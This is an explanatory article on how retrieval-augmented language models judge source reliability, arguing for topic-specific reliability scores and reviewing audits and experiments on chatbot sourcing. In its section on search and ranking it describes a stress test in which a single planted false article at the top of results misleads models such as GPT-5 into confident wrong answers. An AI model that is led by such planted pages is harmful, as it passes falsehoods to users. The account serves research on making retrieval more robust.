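# Teaching language models to weigh source reliability differently by topic

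## What does it mean to trust a source on one topic and not another?

Source reliability is the extent to which the factual statements of a newspaper, website, journal or person turn out to be correct. It usually depends on the subject. A sports daily can be right about nearly every match result and still print poor advice on diet. This matters for large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because they often answer by reading documents from many sources and writing a single reply. When the documents contradict each other, the model has to choose which to follow, and many systems have only one reliability score per source, or none.

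Such systems usually use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means fetching documents and giving them to a language model to answer from. The term comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020). They split a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of up to 100 words. One neural network turned each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content, and another did the same for the user's question. The system then retrieved the few passages whose vectors best matched the question (five or ten during training), and a language model wrote the answer from them, giving more weight to closer matches. The calculation did not account for whether a passage was true. There was little need for that with one encyclopedia as the only source, but later systems applied the same design to collections with thousands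 of sources of very uneven quality.

A source is where a statement comes from, such as an outlet, website, journal, organisation, author or account. Its reliability is the probability that a factual statement it makes is correct. A global score is one reliability figure that a system applies to a source on every topic, while topic-conditional reliability is a separate figure for each pair of source and topic. Reliability also differs from coverage, the probability that a source has anything on the question. A medical journal that never mentions football has no coverage of it, but that doesn't make the journal wrong about football. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) gives each source separate numbers for reliability and coverage.

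### Two sources and a medical question

Suppose source A publishes mostly about sport and is very good at it, while source B publishes equally about sport and medicine and is better at medicine.

| Source | Right on sport | Right on medicine | Share of output on sport | Global score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 60% | 90% | 91.5% |
| B | 70% | 90% | 50% | 80% |

The global score is the average of the topic figures, weighted by how much the source publishes on each topic. For A that is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.915, and for B it is 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.80. A scores well above B largely because it publishes mostly on sport, where it is more accurate. If A published as much medicine as sport, with the same accuracy on each, its global score would be 0.775 and it would rank below B.

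Suppose a reader has a yes/no medical question, such as whether a certain drug is safe to combine with alcohol. A answers yes and B answers no. The reader has no prior reason to favour either answer, so the odds start at 1 to 1. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given evidence, multiplies those odds by a ratio for each piece of evidence. The ratio is the probability of the evidence if the true answer is yes, divided by its probability if the true answer is no.

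With the global scores, the ratio for A's "yes" is 0.915/0.085, or about 10.8, and the ratio for B's "no" is 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. Their product is about 2.7 to 1, which gives A's answer a probability of about 73%. With the medical figures, the ratios are 0.60/0.40, or 1.5, and 0.10/0.90, or about 0.11. Their product is 1 to 6, which lowers the probability of A's answer to about 14%.

Of 100 medical questions that both sources answer, on average both are right on 54, both are wrong on 4, only A is right on 6, and only B is right on 36. So they disagree on 42 questions, and A is right on one in seven of those. A reader who goes by the global scores sides with A every time they disagree and gets 36 of the 42 wrong.

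The same global scores do less damage on sport. When the two sources disagree there, A's answer should get a probability of about 89%, but the global scores still give it 73% because they don't vary by topic. The reader favors the right source, but with too little confidence. When both sources beat chance, a global score makes the reader favor the wrong one only on topics where the higher-scoring source is less reliable, and on other topics it distorts only the reader's confidence.

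### The general formula and its assumptions

The calculation extends to any number of sources. If p is a source's reliability on the topic, then:

*odds of yes after reading = odds of yes before reading × the product of p/(1 − p) over all sources that answer yes × the product of (1 − p)/p over all sources that answer no*

Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them into a probability.

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so the formula becomes a weighted majority vote, which chooses the answer whose supporting sources have the largest total weight. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush showed in 1982 that the chance of error is smallest when a source that is right with probability p gets the weight log(p/(1 − p)), as restated in *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013). On medicine, A's weight is 0.41 and B's is 2.20. A source that is right half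 the time has a weight of zero, and one that is usually wrong has a negative weight, so its "yes" counts as evidence for "no".

With only two sources, both better than chance, this vote always goes to the more reliable one, and *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) shows that its success rate equals that source's own. The outcome in the example therefore depends on which reliability figures are used. A reader who follows A will be right on 60% of medical questions, compared with 90% for a reader who follows B.

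With three sources, the sizes of the weights matter as well as their order. If source C, which is right 65% of the time on medicine, sides with A, a head count favours "yes" by two to one. The weighted vote still favours "no" because the odds of "yes" are 1.5 × 1.86 × 0.11, or about 0.31, which is a probability of 24%.

That last step assumes that C reached its answer independently of A, which is the assumption most likely to fail. If C copied A's article, its agreement adds nothing and the probability stays at 14%. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) uses the case of a guru and his followers to show that a second person's agreement with the guru counts as extra evidence only if that person is more likely to agree when the guru is right than when he is wrong. Followers who agree 80% of the time whether he is right or wrong add no evidence, just like followers who always agree.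 Many news sites reprint the same agency reports, so several matching articles may amount to one source. Berend and Kontorovich make two simplifying assumptions and regard only independence as truly restrictive.

These figures also assume, for convenience, that "yes" and "no" were equally likely beforehand. A reader who already thought "yes" four times as likely as "no" would put the probability that A is right at 40% instead of 14%.

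The formula also requires each source to be equally accurate whether the true answer is yes or no. A website that endorses every remedy it reviews will be right 60% of the time if 60% of the remedies work, but its endorsement carries no information. Finally, the formula requires known reliabilities, which in practice someone has to estimate, and a question that is typical of its topic. A source's 60% accuracy on medicine is an average over easy and hard statements, so its accuracy on an unusual question may be quite different.

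### Relevance, political bias and prestige

Reliability is easy to confuse with three other properties of a source or document. The most important in RAG is relevance, meaning whether a document is about the question. Hwang and colleagues describe standard RAG as ranking documents by relevance alone, so someone could mislead it by writing a false page that closely matches a likely question.

*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports an evaluation in Iceland in which five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed answers from Google's Gemini models about Iceland and the European Union. In the answers that drew on web search, the reviewers flagged 110 cited sources, 87 as untrustworthy and only 23 as irrelevant. Answers with a flagged source addressed the question about as often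 as answers without one (90% against 93%), and the two groups of answers did not differ significantly in how well they read. The flags record reviewers' judgements, not checked errors, so these counts do not measure reliability as defined above. They do show that a page can be relevant to the question, and support a fluent answer, even when informed readers would not want to rely on it.

One simple remedy is to multiply each document's similarity to the question by a reliability figure for its type of source, as *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* does (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026). On a collection of 120 health documents, this raised the share of suitable documents among the top five from 48% to 72%, in a test where labels on the documents revealed which sources were poor. The reliability figure depends on the type of source and not on the question,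 so it works like a global score. This does little harm in a collection of only health documents, where every figure is in effect a health figure. If someone added sports pages to the collection, the scoring would apply the same figures to a subject they were not made for.

Political bias is also separate from factual accuracy. An outlet can lean heavily in what it covers and how it frames it while getting its facts right, and a neutral outlet can be careless with facts. The Icelandic data show how hard it is to separate the two. The reviewers' most common written objection to a web source was that it was partisan or otherwise not objective, and the next most common was that the page was an opinion piece. Einarsson and colleagues also used a national survey of each outlet's readers and found that the heavily flagged outlets had right-leaning, nationalist audiences. They take this as independent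 corroboration of the flags. It seems weaker than that, because the survey data describe an outlet's readers and how independent people think it is, not how often it is wrong, and because the reviewers were already objecting to partisanship.

Bias can make a source less reliable when it has a stake in the answer, often only on that topic. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs by Mark Friedberg and colleagues. They found that 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of studies sponsored by drug companies. The gap does not show which group was closer to the truth, but it is a reason to trust a company less about its own drugs. That reason would not apply to what the company says about, for example, the chemistry of an unrelated compound.

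Prestige is also an imperfect guide to reliability. Goldman distinguishes an objective expert, who has superior knowledge in a domain, from a reputational expert, who is widely believed to have it. Reputation is useful because the two often coincide. Hwang and colleagues raise the same problem with systems that rate documents by the standing of their source. They note that reputation need not match reliability and that many sources have little or no reputation.

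### Why expertise stops at the edge of a field

The philosophy of testimony, which studies when it is reasonable to believe something because someone else has said it, gives a reason to expect reliability to vary by field. Goldman considers a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and has no opinions in the field to test them against. He defines an expert as someone who has many true beliefs in a particular domain and the skill to apply them to new questions there. Because both the beliefs and the skill are specific to a domain, a person who is reliable in one field may not be reliable in another.

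A novice can consider each expert's arguments, how many other experts agree, credentials and third-party appraisals, interests and biases, and past track records. Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of these. Novices can't grade answers in a subject they don't know, but they can often check them later. In 2000, only someone with astronomical training could tell whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. A run of such successes is good evidence of expertise in astronomy but no evidence of expertise in nutrition.

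*Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018) examines what happens when experts judge questions outside their field. The chemist Linus Pauling won Nobel prizes for chemistry and peace, and later promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer and the common cold. Medical researchers tested the treatment and found that it did not have the effects he described. Ballantyne defines a field as a set of questions, which may be very narrow, and an expert as someone who at a given time has enough of the evidence on those questions and enough skill to interpret it. A trespasser lacks the evidence, the skill, or both.

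Ballantyne finds only limited support in psychological research on the transfer of learning for the idea that good thinking in one field carries over to another. Children in Brazil who could do arithmetic correctly while selling corn and peanuts in the street failed at similar problems on paper in a school setting. In a 1991 study by Samuel Wineburg, historians and school pupils tried to reconstruct the Battle of Lexington from conflicting documents, and specialists in American history did better than historians of other subjects. So a good record in one field does not establish a good record in another. An expert's confidence outside their own field isn't much of a guide either, because people who know little about a field often lack the knowledge they would need to notice how little they know.

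Wineburg's results also limit the argument, because the historians from other fields still did better than the pupils. Reliability therefore seems to decline gradually with distance from a source's own field instead of dropping to chance just outside it. Some questions also span several fields. The cause of the mass extinction that ended the Cretaceous period, for example, involves palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography, so a source's reliability score for any one of these would be an incomplete guide.

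Goldman and Ballantyne write about people. Extending their argument to newspapers and websites is a fairly small step, because a newspaper with twenty football reporters and no health desk has the evidence and skills to cover football but not health. The size of such gaps among real outlets is an empirical question.

### Topic is one condition among several

Topic is a convenient way to mark the limits of a source's competence, but reliability can also depend on the author and the section. Hwang and colleagues let a "source" be anything from a single social media account to an entire news site, and a single reliability score for a whole site will hide the difference between its science correspondent and its celebrity columnist. Section matters because an outlet may check its news reports carefully and its opinion pages hardly at all.

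A source's reliability on a topic also depends on when it was written. The Icelandic service also had an archive of several hundred expert answers on the European Union, written and edited between 2011 and 2013. Reviewers flagged 18 citations of it as out of date. The facts had changed since experts first approved the articles, even though the authors and topic were the same.

Reliability also depends on the type of claim. A manufacturer's website is a good source for the weight of its product but a poor one for whether the product is better than its competitors. English Wikipedia's editors follow a similar rule, that reliability depends on context.

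The odds formula can accommodate any of these, because p can stand for reliability under any description, such as "news reports on medicine by this outlet since 2020". But narrower descriptions require more values of p. A thousand outlets and twenty topics need 20,000. Separating news from opinion and dividing the record into five periods brings the total to 200,000, and most of those would rest on very few checked statements or none.

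## How do retrieval systems fail when they misjudge sources?

A RAG system searches for documents, ranks them, reads the highest-ranked ones and writes an answer. Information about the source can get lost at any of these stages. The ranking may ignore who published a page, the model may ignore the publisher's name even when it is shown, and the answer may name a publisher without explaining who that is. A global reliability score for each source would prevent several of these failures. Preventing others requires a score that varies by topic, and a few would happen even with a topic-specific score.

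### Search and ranking

*Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) uses a standard type of search engine for retrieval systems. It scores a document by both the words it shares with the question and how closely their vectors match. Each result shows the publisher's web domain, but the domain doesn't affect the ranking. Such a ranking is most likely to go wrong on odd questions, such as whether to eat rocks, because few people have written serious pages about them.

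In May 2024 Google launched AI Overviews, summaries by its Gemini model that appear above ordinary search results. Soon afterwards some of them told users to put glue on pizza and to eat rocks. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, attribute these answers to joking posts on the forum Reddit and articles in The Onion, a satirical newspaper, which Gemini apparently took at face value. Reddit is useful for hobby advice, but the system had treated both it and The Onion as authorities on food and health. In July 2025 Google was still showing no AI Overview for the searches that had produced these answers.

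A global score would have been enough to exclude The Onion, which is satirical on every subject. A topic-conditional score works better for Reddit, because a global score low enough to keep it out of health answers would also exclude its good advice on bicycle repair. But even a topic-conditional score might not have stopped the glue suggestion. Cooking is a hobby, and Reddit's advice on it may be good on average. The glue suggestion was a joke, and a score averaged over thousands of posts can't identify a single bad one.

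### One false article at the top of the results

Shah and Ozgur measured how much damage a single bad search result can do. They used GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, to generate four small artificial webs with 77 sites and 15,476 articles about invented laws, organisations and court cases. Each site has an adjustable credibility score, a political leaning and biases on particular topics. In the main experiment, 43% of sites had low credibility (0.1 to 0.4) and the rest had high credibility (0.6 to 0.9). Low-credibility sites published as often as the others, so a model could not identify them by volume. The researchers removed any question that GPT-5 answered correctly without searching in at least two of four attempts, which left 587 questions.

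The models could search and open articles for up to 100 rounds, and their instructions included a warning that some sources were unreliable. In the normal condition, the search engine ranked articles by relevance alone. In the other, the researchers added one false article on the question's topic at the top of the first set of results and left all the true articles available.

| Who answered | Correct with normal search | Correct with one false article on top |
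|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| Humans | 98% | 93% |

All four models are from OpenAI. Two smaller ones, o4-mini and o1-mini, got almost nothing right with or without the false article. The article barely changed how much the models searched. GPT-5, for example, used its tools 6.45 times per question without it and 6.61 times with it. The models also remained highly confident in their wrong answers.

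One question asked for the maximum fine for deploying an unlicensed AI agent in financial markets. Four articles on different sites gave the correct figure of $2.5 million. One false article, on a low-credibility site, gave $8.7 million, cited a nonexistent study and described the correct figure as a common mistake. GPT-4o searched once, read only the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. GPT-5 sometimes read five or six articles, including true ones, and still gave the wrong figure.

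A global score for each site would have been enough here, because the false figure came from a site with low credibility on everything. Even without scores, a reader who knew nothing about the five sites could have assumed that each was 60% reliable. If the sites were independent and one of the two figures had to be right, the four sites reporting $2.5 million would give that figure a 77% probability of being correct. GPT-4o didn't weigh the four sites against the one, and GPT-5 did so badly.

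The experiment does not show how much of the damage came from the article's position, because it added a false article written for the purpose and put it first, without testing the same article lower down. Shah and Ozgur therefore treat over-reliance on the top result as a hypothesis. The human figures come from only 50 questions in one of the four webs. People also answered each question both with and without the false article, so some may have remembered the right answer from an earlier attempt without it. That could make 93% somewhat too high, but it can't explain why people did so much better than GPT-5 with normal search.

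Because the artificial sites are biased on particular topics, researchers could use them to test whether a system's trust in a site varies by topic, for example with a site that is reliable on finance but unreliable on health. The published results compare only searches with and without the false article.

### Reading sources of different quality

A model may fail because it can't tell good sources from bad ones, or because it can but doesn't act on the difference. Ahdritz and Kleiman's Synthetic Media Literacy Test, or SMeL Test, helps distinguish these two failures. It uses seven types of source, in roughly descending order of trustworthiness: Encyclopaedia Britannica, the New York Times, Wikipedia, Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan, fanfiction.net, and rambling conspiratorial texts of unknown origin. GPT-4o wrote documents in each style about fictional government agencies, crimes and natural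 disasters. Every document has a web address or other source label, and the instructions tell the model to judge the quality of its sources and discard the less trustworthy ones.

In the first task, the answer, such as an agency's budget, appears only in an untrustworthy document, and the model should reply that it doesn't know. In the second, a reliable and an unreliable document give different figures, and the model should give the figure from the reliable document. In the third, the model writes a summary from one reliable and one unreliable document, and it makes an error if it includes a fact that appears only in the unreliable one. The table gives the range of error rates across sources or pairs of sources.

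| Model | Answering from a bad source | Choosing between two sources | Summary with Reddit as the poor source | Summary with another poor source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37–71% | 3–29% | 57–67% | 5–25% |
| o3 | 99–100% | 1–28% | 61–87% | 41–56% |
| o4-mini | 96–100% | 1–7% | 68–79% | 24–42% |
| GPT-4o | 99–100% | 10–34% | 60–79% | 20–46% |

Ahdritz and Kleiman tested ten models from 2024 and the first half of 2025. Apart from Gemini, every model failed the first task at least 83% of the time, whichever poor source it was given. They did much better when they had to choose between two sources, which suggests that they could recognise differences in quality. For o3, the error rate was 8% or less in eleven of the twelve pairings. Models that reason in writing before they answer, such as o3 and o4-mini, did clearly better on this task. Larger models did not reliably beat smaller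 ones in the same family.

All the models could name the better source when asked. In one case, a Reuters article and an article from an unknown source disagreed about the colour of Colin Powell's shirt. Gemini answered that it didn't know, but when the researchers asked it to explain, it described the Reuters article as more trustworthy. In another case, Gemini noted in its reasoning that a piece of fan fiction was not a factual source, but still named a grant programme from the story in its summary.

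The first task may exaggerate the problem. Its instructions are to discard "less trustworthy" sources, but only one document is relevant, so the model has nothing to compare it with. The models also sometimes suspected that the material was fictional. The summary task avoids the first difficulty because it always includes a better source, but errors are still common.

The models may also have relied on style more than on the name of the source. Ahdritz and Kleiman repeated the second task with 413 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, after inserting a contradictory detail such as the colour of a shirt. Gemini's error rate rose to 24%, from an average of 9% on the artificial documents, and GPT-4o's rose to 29% from 20%. They suggest that the real articles were harder to tell apart because they resembled each other more than a newspaper resembles 4chan.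 They also point out that models learn mostly from text without information about its origin, so style may be the main clue models use.

The order of the documents mattered for some models. Meta's Llama models favoured the earlier document, but GPT-4o often favoured the later one. When Wikipedia and Reddit disagreed, GPT-4o was about 22 percentage points less accurate if Wikipedia came first. A general preference for the first document is therefore unlikely to explain GPT-4o's collapse in Shah and Ozgur's experiment. It seems more likely that the model stopped after the first article, as it did in the example about fines.

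A single global score for each source would be enough to pass the SMeL Test, because the seven sources keep the same order on every topic, with Britannica always above Reddit. But the models already had something close to a global ranking and often failed to apply it. More detailed scores would not help a model that fails to act on a warning in its input.

### Partisan sites in election answers

Deployed chatbots also cite partisan sites without telling the reader that the sites are partisan. NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings for news sites, tested seven chatbots on the 2026 US midterm elections and published the results in *Politico* in September. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one partisan site that looked like a local newspaper, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan.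 In 7.7% of answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text.

The rates were 70.8% for ChatGPT, 54.2% for both Copilot and Perplexity, 50% for Claude, 41.7% for Gemini, 37.5% for Meta AI and 29.2% for Grok. These percentages are consistent with 24 answers per chatbot, which would mean 17 answers for ChatGPT and 7 for Grok. The questions involved twelve partisan sites, six on each side, so the overall rate may not apply to ordinary questions about elections. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

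A separate test by the US broadcaster NPR supports part of the finding. In *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, Huo (2026) reported that ChatGPT was citing sites posing as local news, while Google's products avoided promoting them. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), ChatGPT cited these sites in 19 responses, about half of those in the test. When NPR asked which House candidates in one Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon, which had published 16 stories, all about McCann.

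It isn't clear how ChatGPT's search ranked the Beacon, but a site that publishes only one candidate's policies is a close match for a question about candidates' policies. Publishing volume probably matters too. In NewsGuard's test, left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning sites in 11.9%, and NewsGuard noted that the left-leaning networks had published far more often. More pages mean more chances to match a question and more repetition, which may itself influence a model's answer.

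A topic-conditional score would add nothing for the Beacon, because the site covers only one subject and its score for that subject would be the same as its overall score. Both kinds of score also need a track record. The web address of the Alaska Independent, one of two Alaskan sites that Novaknown describes, was registered on 30 May 2026, less than four months before NewsGuard published its results. A system could give new sites a low score until they have a record, but this would penalise real local newspapers that have just opened.

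Measuring a source's reliability may miss the problem entirely. All 16 stories about McCann could be accurate and still mislead readers about the race, because they leave out the other candidates. Voters need to know who runs the site and why, but NPR could not find out who runs the Beacon. In Alaska, a local newspaper did identify the groups behind two such sites, so a chatbot could have included that information.

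The audit counts only citations, so it does not show how often these sites led to false answers. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) describes a larger test that counted errors. Researchers asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news and found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of the answers about elections. That figure includes all factual errors, whether or not a bad source caused them.

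### Attributing a statement to the wrong source

A reliability score is useful only if the system attaches it to the right source. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that in an earlier NewsGuard audit, chatbots sometimes confused long-established publications with Russian imitations of them. Meta AI made a similar mistake in a test described in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). Asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, it attributed the claim to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it. The claim came from a fake Le Point video spread by Russian state media and a network of pro-Russian websites.

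Relying on any score for Le Point, global or topic-conditional, would have made this error worse. The better the magazine's record, the more confidence the system would have placed in the false claim. The remedy is to check that the publisher issued the statement, for example by finding the article on its website.

Citations can also obscure the origin of a true statement. In Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News*, researchers at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism report that AI search tools invented links and cited syndicated copies of articles. A syndicated copy appears at another outlet's web address, so a system that scores web addresses will rate the site that reprinted the article instead of the newspaper that reported it. Sometimes the cited page doesn't contain the statement. NPR describes research at Washington University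 in St. Louis that found no support in the cited sources for about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews. Scoring those sources more accurately would not have corrected the claims.

### Propaganda and state media

In June 2024, NewsGuard found that leading chatbots repeated stories from one Russian disinformation network 32% of the time and cited the network's fake local newspapers as authorities (Sadeghi, 2024, *Top 10 Generative AI Models Mimic Russian Disinformation Claims*). In a separate series of NewsGuard tests, on false claims in the news generally, chatbots repeated the claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026).

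The most recent test is more encouraging. In July 2026 NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. Half the questions assumed that the story was true. The chatbots corrected the falsehood about three-quarters of the time. They left it entirely unchallenged less often than ordinary search results, which NPR counted as failing if every relevant link on the first page repeated the false story. The AI summaries on search pages did worse than both the chatbots and the ordinary results. The tests used different questions and scoring rules, so their figures can't reliably show a trend, but this one shows that chatbots with web access can often correct a false story even when pages repeating it are easy to find.

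Sources still seemed to matter, since Claude's unsuccessful answers cited state-aligned outlets more often than its successful ones did. The outlets may have misled it, or some questions may have been harder because they had few good sources. Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher whom NPR interviewed, found that AI tools make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce, which fits the second explanation. A score of either kind can lower the weight of the bad pages, but it can't supply the missing good ones. In that situation the model should say that it doesn't know, which the Tow Center found chatbots were generally bad at.

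State media are also the clearest case for topic-conditional scores. In the test that The Star describes, 35% of answers about foreign policy cited state-controlled outlets such as China's Global Times or Russia's RT. Some of these citations may have been appropriate, since a state outlet is a good source for its government's official position. The same outlet may also be accurate about sports results or railway openings but unreliable about a war its government is fighting. With a single score for all topics, a retrieval system would either discard the outlet's useful reports along with its propaganda or accept both.

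ChatGPT drew this kind of distinction in one of its answers in the NPR test. Asked how many people had signed an online petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, it warned that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited petition data. China's government has an obvious stake in that number.

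## Do language models already trust sources differently by topic?

ChatGPT's warning about the petition in Taiwan is only one answer, and the wording of the pages may have prompted it as much as the names of the outlets. To isolate the effect of a name, researchers give a model the same content under different source names and record which version it picks. If the model consistently favours the version attributed to a particular source, it has a source preference. Models clearly have such preferences, and some of them change with the subject, but it is much less clear whether those changes reflect any knowledge of which subjects a source is accurate on.

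### The same content under different names

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve fairly small models from six developers, all released in 2024 or 2025. In the direct test, a model ranked two sources given only their names. In the indirect test, it chose between two items with sources attached.

For research papers, the indirect test showed the model two paraphrases of the same title and abstract, each with the name of a journal or conference. The test used 50 of these venues, ten from each of five fields, and every pair of venues appeared equally often. For shopping, the model saw one product listed at two of 70 online shops with the same price and description. For news, it saw two generated articles about the same event.

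Models chose the New England Journal of Medicine in 96% of its comparisons when the papers were about health and medicine, but in only 19% when they were about computer vision, the study of how computers interpret images. They chose the electronics retailer Best Buy in 97% of its comparisons for electronics and 51% for groceries. Models favoured ACL, a computational linguistics conference, over the computer vision conference CVPR for linguistics papers, but their preference reversed for vision papers. A model that gave each venue one fixed score could not produce that reversal.

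In their discussion, Khan and colleagues do not say which model or models the percentages come from, and the strength of the preferences varied a lot between models. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, chose every online shop equally often. Larger models generally had stronger preferences.

The effect of topic was weaker for news, perhaps because most news outlets cover many topics. The list included a few specialist outlets, such as SCOTUSblog, which covers the US Supreme Court, and the medical news site STAT. Comparing those two on court stories and health stories would be a better test than comparing two general newspapers.

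Some research venues were also exceptions. PNAS, which publishes work from all the sciences, and Nature Human Behaviour ranked highly whatever the topic. Symmetry, a physics and mathematics journal, ranked above a machine translation workshop for papers on computational linguistics. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models may favour prestige or may not know some venues. Prestige is a plausible explanation for the first two but seems a weaker one for Symmetry. The word "workshop" may have made the machine translation venue sound minor.

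The direct and indirect rankings often differed. For example, GPT-4.1 Mini tended to favour news sources with fewer followers when it compared follower counts directly, but sources with more followers when it chose between articles. Asking a model which sources it trusts is therefore a poor substitute for observing its choices.

### News selection and search agents

Source names also affect models' choices between articles that differ in content. Khan and colleagues took 3,855 news events from AllSides, a site that shows a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article on each event, and had the models choose one article to publish. Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlet names but left the articles unchanged, the choices shifted towards the articles that now had the favoured names. An instruction to ignore preconceptions about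 news sources did little to reduce this preference and sometimes increased it.

In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) studied agents (models that carry out a task in several steps) as they searched the web for products, hotels and research papers. They ran twelve models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on 4,822 requests. A separate model judged which of the user's requirements each search result met, without seeing the result's source. The researchers then compared results that met the same requirements but came from different sources. They rotated each list so that every result appeared once in each position.

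All twelve models preferred some sources and avoided others in all three domains, and these preferences were mostly the same across models. For example, ten preferred Booking.com and half avoided Expedia. Song and colleagues also looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other, counting only cases where the agent chose exactly one of the two. Across models and domains, agents chose the worse item a median of 68% of the time when it came from a preferred source and the better item came from an avoided one, 2% when the sources were reversed, and 19% when the agent had no clear preference about either source.

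The source's name probably explains only part of the 68%. Items from a preferred source may have other appealing qualities that the list of requirements missed. Song and colleagues therefore swapped the source names on pairs of equally good items. In every domain, every model was more likely to select an item under a preferred name, by 2.5 to 64.7 percentage points. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the difference was 27 points for products and 14 for papers.

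These results provide little evidence on whether trust varies by topic, because each source has one score within its domain. An agent might favour Amazon for books but avoid it for garden furniture, and a single score would average the two.

### Conflicts over facts

Choosing what to recommend is different from choosing what to believe. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested belief more directly, with 13 models whose parameters anyone can download. They wrote pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings, products and other things. The two tables in a pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between answer A and answer B. Each model answered first without sources and then with a fictional source attached to each table. The measure is:

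*source preference = probability of A with the sources named − probability of A with no sources named*

If a model gives answer A a probability of 50% without sources, and 70% when A comes from a government agency and answer B from a social media user, its preference for the agency is 20 percentage points. Subtracting the probability without sources corrects for any preference the model already had for the answer itself. Schuster and colleagues averaged this difference over 7,440 pairs, each shown in both orders.

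Overall, the models ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and named individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 preferred both government agencies and newspapers to either kind of individual. All 13 also tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

When the researchers showed a social media user's table twice and the government's table once, every model switched from the government's version to the user's, and the preference moved by an average of 30 points. Showing the same table under two different users' names moved it by 34 points. But when they put both users' names above a single table, it moved by only 6 points and the models still preferred the government's version. The models responded to the number of copies and barely to the number of sources, whereas under the odds formula the number of sources should matter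 much more.

Telling the models not to let repetition influence them helped, but usually not enough. Schuster and colleagues then trained a copy of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to give the same answers with repetition as the original gave without it. The training penalised departures from the original's no-repetition probabilities, both when nothing was repeated (20% of the penalty) and when one table appeared twice (80%). They trained it with newspapers and named individuals as the sources and tested it with government agencies and social media users.

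The training, combined with a prompt to consider credibility, cut the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55, in conflicts between a government agency and a table with no source. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the agency. Because the method protects whatever preferences a model already has, a model that trusts a source equally on every topic will still do so afterward.

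Schuster and colleagues did not test topic or expertise, though they mention NASA on the moon landing as a case where a source has special authority. They did match government agencies to the subject, so that a civil registry, for instance, reported facts about people. Part of the government's lead may therefore come from apparent expertise. Having the civil registry report on buildings or products instead would be an easy way to check this. Most models also slightly preferred a newspaper from the same place as the subject of the table. This may be a weak form of trust that depends on the subject, or the models may just have responded to the same place name appearing twice.

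### Where credibility sits inside a model

A model could store one credibility value for each outlet or several values for different subjects. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) studied the internals of vision-language models, which process images as well as text. They made screenshots of six neutral news articles under the names of eight real outlets and asked the models whether each came from a credible, trustworthy news source. They compared the models' scores for "yes" and "no".

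Changing only the name at the top of the page moved the odds of "yes" from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 2025 Alibaba model, from about 555 to 1 for the New York Times to about 1 to 99 for the National Enquirer. The model's ranking of eight outlets was similar to that of Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets (the correlation was 0.88, but with so few outlets the plausible range is 0.26 to 1). The model rated the Daily Mail much higher than the website does.

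Liao and Cao also wrote a well-sourced and a sensational version of each article with the same facts. The outlet's name influenced the model's answer about 1.8 times as much as the quality of the sourcing did. The model did notice the sourcing, though. When asked whether an article cited specific sources, it gave answers that depended on the text and hardly at all on the outlet.

To find where the judgement forms, they copied the model's internal state at one layer from a run that named one outlet into a run that named another, and checked whether the answer changed. Copying the state at any of roughly the first 60% of layers hardly changed the answer. The effect appeared abruptly at layers 19 to 21 of 28, and at about the same relative depth in a model from another family. They also found a direction in the model's internal state that corresponded to credibility. Shifting the state along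 this direction reduced the influence of the outlet's name by 41%, and the same direction worked on seven outlets they had not used to find it.

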